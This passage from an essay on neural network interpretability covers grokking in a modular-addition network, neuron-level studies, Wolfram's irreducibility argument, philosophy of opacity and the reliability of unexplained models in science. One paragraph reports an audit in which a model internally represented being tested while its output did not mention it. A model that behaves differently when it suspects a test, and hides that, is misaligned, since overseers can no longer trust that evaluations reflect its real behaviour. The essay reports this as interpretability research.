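| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Guessing would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten sums the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything the explanation leaves out slightly improves the network's performance. An explanation that only happened to resemble the network's activity would be very unlikely to pass both tests.

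*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. A mechanistic explanation therefore describes a particular trained network, and researchers have to check whether it also holds for another.

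### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first described this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking.

The network learned addition more gradually than its test accuracy alone suggests, and the mechanism was in place well before that accuracy jumped. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could track how it formed. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did using only its five final frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and hardly used those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circular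 mechanism grew steadily, although test performance hardly changed. The test error dropped only afterwards, when the memorised answers faded.

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, seems to drive the change. The circular mechanism needs less total weight than the memorized answers do, so the penalty favours it once both fit the training pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking took much longer with a weaker penalty and did not happen without some form of regularization. Good generalization depended on regularization here, unlike in the image networks of Zhang and colleagues. The delay disappeared with more training pairs. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and a mechanics of training would have to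 make predictions of this kind.

Delayed generalization also occurs in linear models, where no algorithm takes shape. Suppose that in one direction new inputs have a standard deviation of 1, but the training inputs happen to have a standard deviation of only 0.1. This is common when there are barely more examples than features. Let c be the error in the weight for that direction, starting at 1. The typical error in the answer is then c for a new input and 0.1c for a training input. Under gradient flow, c shrinks at a rate equal to the variance of the training inputs:

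c = e^(−0.01t)

If an answer counts as right when it is within 0.05 of the truth, the model gets a typical training example right at time 69 and a typical new one at time 300. The weight improves smoothly, and the late jump in accuracy comes from the 0.05 cutoff. So a jump in test accuracy is poor evidence that a network has discovered a rule. For the addition network, the evidence of a rule comes from the weights and the interventions.

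### Neurons in large models

Working out the addition network took a lot of manual effort, even though it had only 512 hidden units and one task. A large language model has millions of hidden units, or neurons, and researchers have argued for years about whether the neuron is the right part to study. Anthropic (2023) said the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity as a longer list of features that are easier to interpret.

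*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its main examples, including one that Cammarata had helped to find. In the old image network, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them did. Cammarata also studied a language model with 32 billion weights, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs make sense in light of how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well.

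Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% comes from preliminary audits. The figure depends on how much weak activity one includes and what one counts as a single job. A generous reader can find a common theme in almost any list, so the dead-salmon warning applies here.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoided part of this problem by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, one neuron responds both to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at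 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

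These findings make the parts of a large model look much more readable than they did in 2023, but they don't yet explain how the parts work together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. With about 8% of the neurons in the selected parts of one model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) held the loss to the same 2.9% increase in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of a single prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it had a clear label.

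Two leading teams have meanwhile turned away from complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda had joined, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of detail. Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved. A complete account has also proved difficult. These reasons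 are evidence about difficulty and urgency, and a team could make the same decision while believing that a complete account exists.

### Wolfram's argument that there is no mechanism to find

The physicist and software company founder Stephen Wolfram thinks the search for mechanisms will mostly fail, however long it goes on. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced neural networks with much simpler systems that he could draw in full. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each position applies one of two simple rules to its neighbours. To train it, he changed the rule at one random position and kept the change unless the result got worse.

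The method worked surprisingly well. Wolfram trained grids whose patterns died out after exactly 50 steps, and others that approximated a mathematical function after 50,000 attempted changes. Each run gave a different solution, and in most of them he could not recognise a mechanism. For the 50-step task, a person can build a simple solution by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place. Training usually produced a complicated one instead that happened to work.

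Wolfram explains this with computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no way to find its result much faster than by running every step. He thinks even very simple programs commonly behave this way, and that training picks out whichever complicated behaviour happens to match the goal. If so, one could trace every step inside a trained network and still be unable to explain why it works. He concludes that machine learning won't have a traditional mathematical science or "general narrative explanation". This is a stronger claim than saying the explanation is hard to find, and it is a serious case for the Beyond-comprehension reading of "mysterious".

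The argument depends on training finding disorderly computations even when orderly ones would work. Wolfram's grids support this, but the addition network is a clear counterexample. One reason may be that Wolfram's training did not penalise complexity, while weight decay removed the memorised answers from the addition network. Size may also matter, since Wolfram observes that the smallest solutions tend to look random while readable ones take more room. His conventional network was about the smallest that could do its job, whereas large networks have more room than they need.

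A computation can also look disorderly because the observer is using the wrong tools. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, and researchers concluded that their algorithm was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent disorder came from analysing the networks with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 + 3 = 5, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Analysed in terms of these positions, the network uses few frequencies and its algorithm is readable. Wolfram's failure to see a mechanism in his pictures is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

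Still, mathematicians had understood modular arithmetic for two centuries before anyone trained a network on it, so researchers knew what a neat solution would look like. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to recognize a cat. The arithmetic results show that training can find orderly mechanisms, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so on photographs or text.

Wolfram's argument also depends on the computations inside networks being irreducible, which he expects but doesn't prove. The addition network's computation is reducible, because anyone can get the same answer by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. Nobody knows whether the computations inside language models are irreducible. Experiments that silence neurons show that a model can do without most of its neurons on any given token, but one has to run the model to find out which neurons are active, so the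 experiments don't provide a shortcut for predicting its answer.

But suppose Wolfram is right about large models. Irreducibility concerns how long it takes to reach a result, which has little to do with the length of a description. A one-line rule can generate a pattern that nobody can predict without running it. Likewise, a network can compress to a small file and still be impossible to follow. The compression bounds therefore neither refute Wolfram nor make networks comprehensible. A long description can also be understandable. A car's workshop manual runs to hundreds of pages, but a mechanic can follow it because each chapter covers a part that makes sense by itself.

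### Explanations at a coarser level

Wolfram's argument is weakest where it moves from "no shortcut to the exact result" to "no explanation". A doctor can explain a heart attack by a blocked artery without following the molecules in the blood or being able to predict the hour of the attack. Explanations in biology, the field to which Simon and colleagues compare interpretability, are rarely more exact than this, yet we don't conclude that the body is incomprehensible.

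Wolfram accepts a version of this point. He says every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can describe simply, and he counts the laws of nature among them. Smooth training curves suggest that networks have such pockets too. He questions whether these regularities concern anything people want to know. Brain waves are regular but reveal little about what someone is thinking.

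Some of the regularities found since seem to be of the useful kind. The hundred or so neurons that control agreement affect something a grammarian would recognise. Arora and colleagues also changed a model's answer to a multi-step question by steering the neurons responsible for one step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) works at a still coarser level. It trains one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

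A description that allows good reconstruction must carry information about the activity, but it doesn't have to mean what it appears to mean, because the two models train together and nothing in the training directly rewards truthful or readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with independent methods. Lindsey's team uses such tools in monitoring but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

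How coarse an explanation can be depends on what someone wants to know. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer can stop after finding the few parts that change the answer when altered. An engineer who wants to be sure that a model will never behave in a certain way needs a more complete explanation, because the behaviour may depend on parts that nobody has explained. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 3% of them are unexplained, the behaviour could depend on any of those 60,000.

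## Opacity and understanding in science

An engineer who wants to rule out bad behaviour has to understand the network itself, but scientists usually want to use a network to learn about something else. A dermatologist who trains a network on photographs of skin wants to learn about cancer, and a physicist who trains one on particle collisions wants to learn about particles. Philosophers of science disagree about how much these scientists can learn about the world from a network whose workings they don't understand.

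### Epistemic opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from a debate about computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, roughly those that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

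Opacity in this sense depends on both the process and the person, and it can change. A student may need to see a step in a proof that a professor considers trivial, and a colleague's calculation stops being opaque once you have worked through it. A large network stays opaque to everyone because its calculations are too long for anyone to work through. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 2,000 years to calculate a single word of output from a model with 70 billion weights.

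Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, paraphrases the idea more loosely, as an inability to follow the steps in time for the result to be useful. In this version, opacity depends partly on how much checking a result is worth. The post adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way. For example, a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance can't list every step that led to the diagnosis.

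### The earlier dispute over simulation

Philosophers had already argued about whether science changes in nature when machines carry out too many steps for people to follow. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, held that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". Some had said that simulations create parallel worlds in which scientists run experiments. Frigg and Reiss replied that scientists constantly study one thing to learn about another, as when they test mice to learn about people or put a model wing in a wind tunnel to learn about an aeroplane.

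Frigg and Reiss conclude that the need for a computer doesn't change how an equation relates to the world. Their best example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. A physicist can solve the equation of motion on paper if the hinge is locked, but if it is free, only a computer can work out the motion, and only approximately. Each symbol means the same thing in both cases, with α standing for the angle at the hinge and x for the position of the weight.

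Frigg and Reiss do accept that simulation brought one new difficulty into scientific modelling. When a model solved on paper fails to match the data, its assumptions must be wrong. If a simulation fails, though, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the approximate calculation, and even a success may come from two errors that cancel out. The physicist Pierre Duhem had described the general problem, that scientists can often test their assumptions only together.

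Humphreys replied that knowing what the symbols mean is only part of what it takes to apply a theory. Scientists also need results in time to use them. A weather model that takes a million years to run can't predict anything, so he dismissed talk of a future computer that calculates everything instantly as "a philosophical fantasy". If a mathematician found an exact solution for the hinged pendulum, the opacity would disappear even though the symbols' meaning hadn't changed.

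Humphreys makes a good case that simulation put scientists in a new position, because they now depend on calculations that no person or team could reproduce. His claim that this requires a new theory of knowledge is less convincing, because people have long relied on instruments and colleagues they couldn't check. He acknowledges the parallel with large research teams but thinks the source of the opacity is very different.

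Whoever is right about simulation, the pendulum argument doesn't apply to neural networks. It relies on a person having decided what α stands for, and nobody decided what, for example, the four-thousandth number in a network's middle layer stands for. That number may not stand for anything people have a word for.

### Parts that nobody defined

| Method | Why nobody can follow every step | What a single part means |
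|---|---|---|
| Weather simulation | Too many calculations | The air pressure, say, at one place and time |
| Computer-assisted proof | Too many cases | A step that follows a stated rule of logic |
| Random forest | Too many branches | A question about one input, such as whether the patient is over 60 |
| Neural network | Too many multiplications | Whatever role training gave it, which people have to find out afterwards |

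All four are opaque by Humphreys's definition, but they are not equally worrying. A mathematician can check a long proof with a second, very simple program because the rules of logic determine whether each step is correct, but there are no such rules for checking the steps a network takes to reach the output "melanoma".

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the important difference is in the last column. Deep networks learn features that people can't readily interpret, whereas chemists describe molecules by their formulas, physicists describe electrons by mass and spin, and traditional machine learning used attributes that people had defined. Medicine and neuroscience also lack complete explanations, yet nobody calls them alchemy, and complexity can't be the whole problem, because brains and large collections of molecules are complex too. Nguyen adds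 that researchers often can't tell at which level to look for an explanation, because the cause of a behaviour might be single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data.

This explains what is unusual about networks better than their size does, but the contrast is less sharp than Nguyen suggests. Brains also learn their features, and neuroscientists have to discover by experiment what a given cell responds to. How hard features are to interpret also depends on the state of research, and the 2026 studies of language models found a clear main function for most of the neurons they examined. Well-defined parts don't guarantee understanding either. A random forest trained on photographs might test whether the pixel in row 40, column 12 is brighter than 0.3. Half a million such tests explain very little, even though each one is clear.

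The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity in deep networks. How-opacity concerns the way training changes a network's function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what the network has learned. These roughly match the questions of why training works and what a trained network computes. Boge argues that what-opacity is peculiar to deep networks and doesn't reduce to the opacity of simulations. Someone who writes a simulation starts from a theory of the subject and knows what the program's quantities represent, whereas a network is an instrument for prediction. A network can therefore lead scientists to discoveries long before anyone can explain them.

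The claim that what-opacity is peculiar to networks seems too strong. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, similarly distinguishes opaque inference from opaque training, and points out that people commonly describe the inferences of some kernel methods and combined models as opaque too. The problem also predates machine learning. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman extracted a single factor from people's scores on different tests, and psychologists have argued ever since about what it measures.

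Even simulations can raise a version of the problem. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have "a mountain of computer tape" but could not recognise turbulence in it without already having the concept. What-opacity is therefore an old difficulty. It has become much more common because scientists now use learned features for problems where they once chose the variables themselves.

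### A test on photographs of skin

An opaque model can still help scientists to understand a phenomenon. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, begins with a medical model that predicts conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its rivals but is more opaque. Sullivan argues that scientists who choose such models need not be trading understanding for accuracy, because the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. While link uncertainty is high, a model shows only how the phenomenon might work. With more evidence for the link, the same model can help to explain how the phenomenon actually works, even though the model's inner steps are no easier to follow.

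A network can estimate from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is a melanoma. Doctors have plenty of evidence from biopsies that melanomas tend to look different from harmless moles, so the link between the photographs and the disease seems secure.

But suppose the doctors who took the training photographs often placed a ruler beside marks that worried them, so a ruler appears in 80% of the pictures of melanomas and 20% of the pictures of moles. With equal numbers of each, a network that relies only on rulers is right 80% of the time, and it does just as well on new photographs from the same clinics. In a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture, it would classify every mole as a melanoma.

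The evidence from biopsies is sound, but it connects the disease to how the skin looks, which this network ignores. So the evidence for a link depends partly on what the network responds to. Researchers can find that out without examining the weights, by covering the rulers and seeing whether the predictions change. Sullivan has since said that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on, which fits this case well. The remaining disagreement is about how much scientists need to know about those features.

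| What researchers have established | What they can now understand about melanoma |
|---|---|
| The network is accurate on new photographs from the same clinics | Nothing yet, because it may be detecting rulers |
| It stays accurate without rulers and in other clinics | The look of the skin carries information about the disease |
| It responds to a particular texture at the edge of the mark | Which visible sign distinguishes melanomas |
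| Malignant cells produce that texture in a known way | Why melanomas look as they do |

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. They accept the claim for a weak sense of the word, which the second row of the table would probably satisfy. But if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, they think the claim is false and that scientists' poor understanding of networks does limit what they can understand by using them. The third row supports this objection, because if the network uses a sign that no doctor has described, its accuracy shows that the sign exists but not what it is.

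The fourth row shows the limit of their objection. Doctors already use a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. The checklist is completely transparent, but it doesn't explain why malignant cells grow that way. Researchers who could read every feature in the network would likewise still need biology to explain the growth.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that values other than the pursuit of knowledge affect the problem of opacity, even among researchers with the same interests. Evidence that justifies further study of a skin texture may be much weaker than the evidence a clinic needs before it sends patients home.

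Physicists face the same gap between prediction and explanation. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write that even an oracle with perfect predictions would not provide scientific insight, because people would still want to ask why. They give neural networks the lowest score for interpretability, 1 out of 5, and linear regression a 5. But they stress that a complicated model may have learned something simple, as the network that adds on a circle did. Conversely, people may identify exactly which features a model tracks and find that the features make no sense to them.

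### Answers that nobody understands

In December 2026 the journalist Grace Huckins published *The Prediction Revolution*, a book about science that predicts without explaining. The Living Library's notice of the book mentions AI "oracles" that have helped scientists design drug candidates and helped paralysed people speak again. If prediction alone can do this much good, it's fair to ask whether scientists still need to understand what they predict.

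Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks they do. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from the book in which Krenn expects computers to produce solutions, probably in the near future, that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

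Physicists have had unexplained answers before. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off, and nobody could explain it until Niels Bohr did in 1913. But Balmer's formula fits on one line, so everyone could see what needed explaining. A network with a billion weights gives researchers no such compact statement of what to explain. Nguyen raises the possibility that some networks have no short description that a person could follow, which is the Beyond-comprehension reading of "mysterious". If so, Krenn's remedy would fail, because it assumes that the solutions can be broken into parts that people can understand.

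Chess offers some evidence on whether people can learn from a system that surpasses them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a weaker line, and looked for a direction in which the preferred line scored higher, using as few of the network's features as possible. They checked the method on ideas players already have names for. When they strengthened the direction for one of these ideas, the network solved more puzzles based on that idea.

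They then kept only the candidate concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another program could learn from examples. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles.

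| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |
| All | 52 | 13 (25%) | 24 (46%) |

If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a gain this large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. But puzzles on the same concept aren't independent, and Schut and colleagues say the difficulty may have varied. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

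The comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn to advance and attack it, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which in one line of play would make it worthwhile to give up the queen four moves later. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's calculations and solved two of four new ones afterwards. With another concept, about using extra space to make up for lost pieces, a player found the right move before the lesson but missed the right one in a new position afterwards.

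Wetzel and colleagues mention one test of understanding a theory, which is whether people can anticipate its results without working through the full derivation. Some of the grandmasters passed a similar test by finding AlphaZero's move in new positions without its enormous search. This counts against any claim that such systems' knowledge is always beyond human comprehension. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that looked teachable.

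It is also unclear how far the method would work outside chess. Newsroom America reports two doubts from the excerpt: science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Unlike a chess player, who needs only to find a good move, a physicist has to explain why an answer is right.

The study is also relevant to the disagreement between Sullivan and her critics. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves alone, much as Sullivan's view would suggest. But Schut and colleagues had to look inside the network to choose which positions to show them.

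## When scientists can rely on an unexplained model

Much scientific work needs only a correct answer, though a physicist who asks why it is correct also needs an explanation. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years, relying on evidence that it worked, before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. But Wetzel and colleagues call interpretability crucial for trust in a neural network, because it lets researchers check that the model uses meaningful patterns and not artifacts or biases in its data. Whether scientists can do without interpretability depends on what they use the model for and how closely new cases resemble the ones they have checked.

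### Finding candidates and supplying evidence

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at an idea from the reasons for believing it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction between discovery and justification to neural networks. If a network only suggests where to look, and scientists then establish the result by other means, the network's opacity doesn't weaken the result.

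Duede's clearest case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature, but they had no definite conjecture. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then identified the three measurements that affected the predictions most. They guessed a formula from these three, found counterexamples, corrected the formula and proved the result. The network doesn't appear in the proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

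In the other case, researchers trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They measured how often it ranked a place that had an aftershock above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecast would score 1. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, three of which accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists can now judge a theory that uses those quantities on its own merits.

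An independent check covers only the candidates that a network proposes. Suppose a network picks 100 molecules out of a million and laboratory tests confirm that 30 of them work. Chemists can rely on those 30, but if the million included 3,000 molecules that work, they have found only 1% of them, and the tests don't show how many they missed. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, accepts that networks are useful for generating candidates, but notes that some users need to know how many cases a network misses. Others, such as the operators of real-time safety systems, can't wait for a separate check.

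Scorzato and Duede classify protein structure prediction differently. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. Scorzato lists protein folding among the uses in which an independent test eventually settles whether the prediction is right. Duede instead gives it as an example of scientists treating a network's output as a finding. Both descriptions fit some of biologists' work. A biologist who compares one predicted shape with X-ray measurements is testing the prediction. But AlphaFold's database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), and nobody can measure more than a small fraction of them. A biologist who counts how often a feature occurs across thousands of predicted shapes is using the predictions as evidence.

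### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Ordinary statistics can make this second kind of work sound. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. To estimate an average, they take the mean prediction and subtract the mean error found in the measured cases:

estimate = (average of N predictions) − (average of prediction minus truth over n measured cases)

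Suppose astronomers want to know what share of the galaxies in a survey have spiral arms. A network classifies 62% of 10,000 galaxies as spirals. Experts then examine another 400 galaxies picked at random from the same survey and find 228 spirals. The network counts 248 in the same 400, because it wrongly includes 28 galaxies and misses 8. It therefore overestimates the share by 20 in 400, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

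The margin of error at 95% confidence has two sources, the sample of errors and the sample of predictions:

margin = 1.96 √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

Here the variances are about 0.088 and 0.24, which gives a margin of 0.03.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the 10,000 predictions as true | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Use only the 400 expert labels | 0.57 | 0.05 |
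| Correct the predictions with the labels | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Treating the predictions as true gives the smallest margin of error, but the resulting answer is almost certainly wrong. Without the network, the experts would have to examine about 1,000 galaxies to reach a margin of 0.03.

The astronomers don't need to know how the network recognises a spiral. A better network makes the answer more precise, but the calculation is valid even if the network labels each galaxy by coin toss. In that case the margin of error grows to about 0.07, and the astronomers would do better to ignore the network.

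Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a study that had used AlphaFold to investigate whether certain chemical modifications of proteins occur more often in regions with no fixed shape. When they treated AlphaFold's predictions as true, they considerably overestimated the association. With the correction, they needed 316 measured examples to show that the association was real, compared with 799 without any predictions. In six applications, including studies of galaxies and of forest loss in the Amazon, the method cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%, while treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the true value every time.

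The formula for the average is decades old, so scientists needed no new statistics to make claims about averages with an unexplained model. Survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator, and they used it to combine a cheap, rough measurement of everyone with an expensive, accurate measurement of a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

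The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases represent the whole population and the model did not train on them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) examined these conditions in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, using satellite predictions of house prices. When they reused 1,000 labelled cases for training, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time for some of the values being estimated. In another test, they made expensive houses more likely to have a label, and every method gave biased answers, including the one that ignored the predictions.

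Researchers can't fully verify either condition from the data. They can't check whether the missing prices differ from the known ones. And if the predictions come from a large language model whose developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't tell whether that data included the labels. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers must justify these assumptions by how they designed the study and what they know about the subject.

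The method also can't show for certain whether the network is right about a single case. The astronomers know that about 57% of galaxies are spirals, but they don't know which of the network's answers are wrong. Similarly, a patient with a suspicious mole can't tell from a network's overall accuracy whether its diagnosis of that mole is correct.

### Leaks from the test data

A held-out test set is meant to keep scientists from fooling themselves, but it often fails because of leakage. Leakage is a link between a model's inputs and the right answers that exists only because of how someone collected or prepared the data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types. In one study, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether the patient was taking blood pressure drugs. In another, images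 of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the researchers wanted to make claims about new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it checked. These reviews were looking for errors, so their figures don't show how common leakage is across science. The figures also leave out errors that are visible only in a paper's code.

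The most thorough test comes from research on predicting civil wars. In the 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan searched for recent papers on the subject and found twelve that had used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. They reran the analyses and found serious errors in four. These were the only papers claiming that complex models such as random forests clearly beat the decades-old method of logistic regression.

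In one of the four, over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and the researchers had used a program to fill them in. The program worked on the training and test data together, including the labels for whether each test case was a war. If countries at war in the training data exported little farm produce, the program would tend to fill in a low figure for the wars in the test set and a higher one for the rest. A model that predicts war from low farm exports would then do well on this test even if the real figures showed no such pattern.

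After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, on the same scale as the aftershock scores. No reader could have found any of the four errors in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which researchers must explain why their test data are separate from their training data, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases represent the cases they want to make claims about.

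None of the complex models was a deep network. Leakage comes from careless handling of data, so a transparent model can have it too, but it is easier to catch in a model with few inputs. A doctor who sees "takes blood-pressure drugs" at the top of a short list of coefficients will know that something is wrong.

### Rebuilding a famous test

Even a clean test set measures a model's accuracy only on the cases it contains. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same sources and gave human labellers the same instructions. They tested models from about ten years of research on 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

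| Model | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Chance can't explain these drops, since it would move a score by only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. If researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test pictures, as many people suspected, recent models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, but they gained more. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

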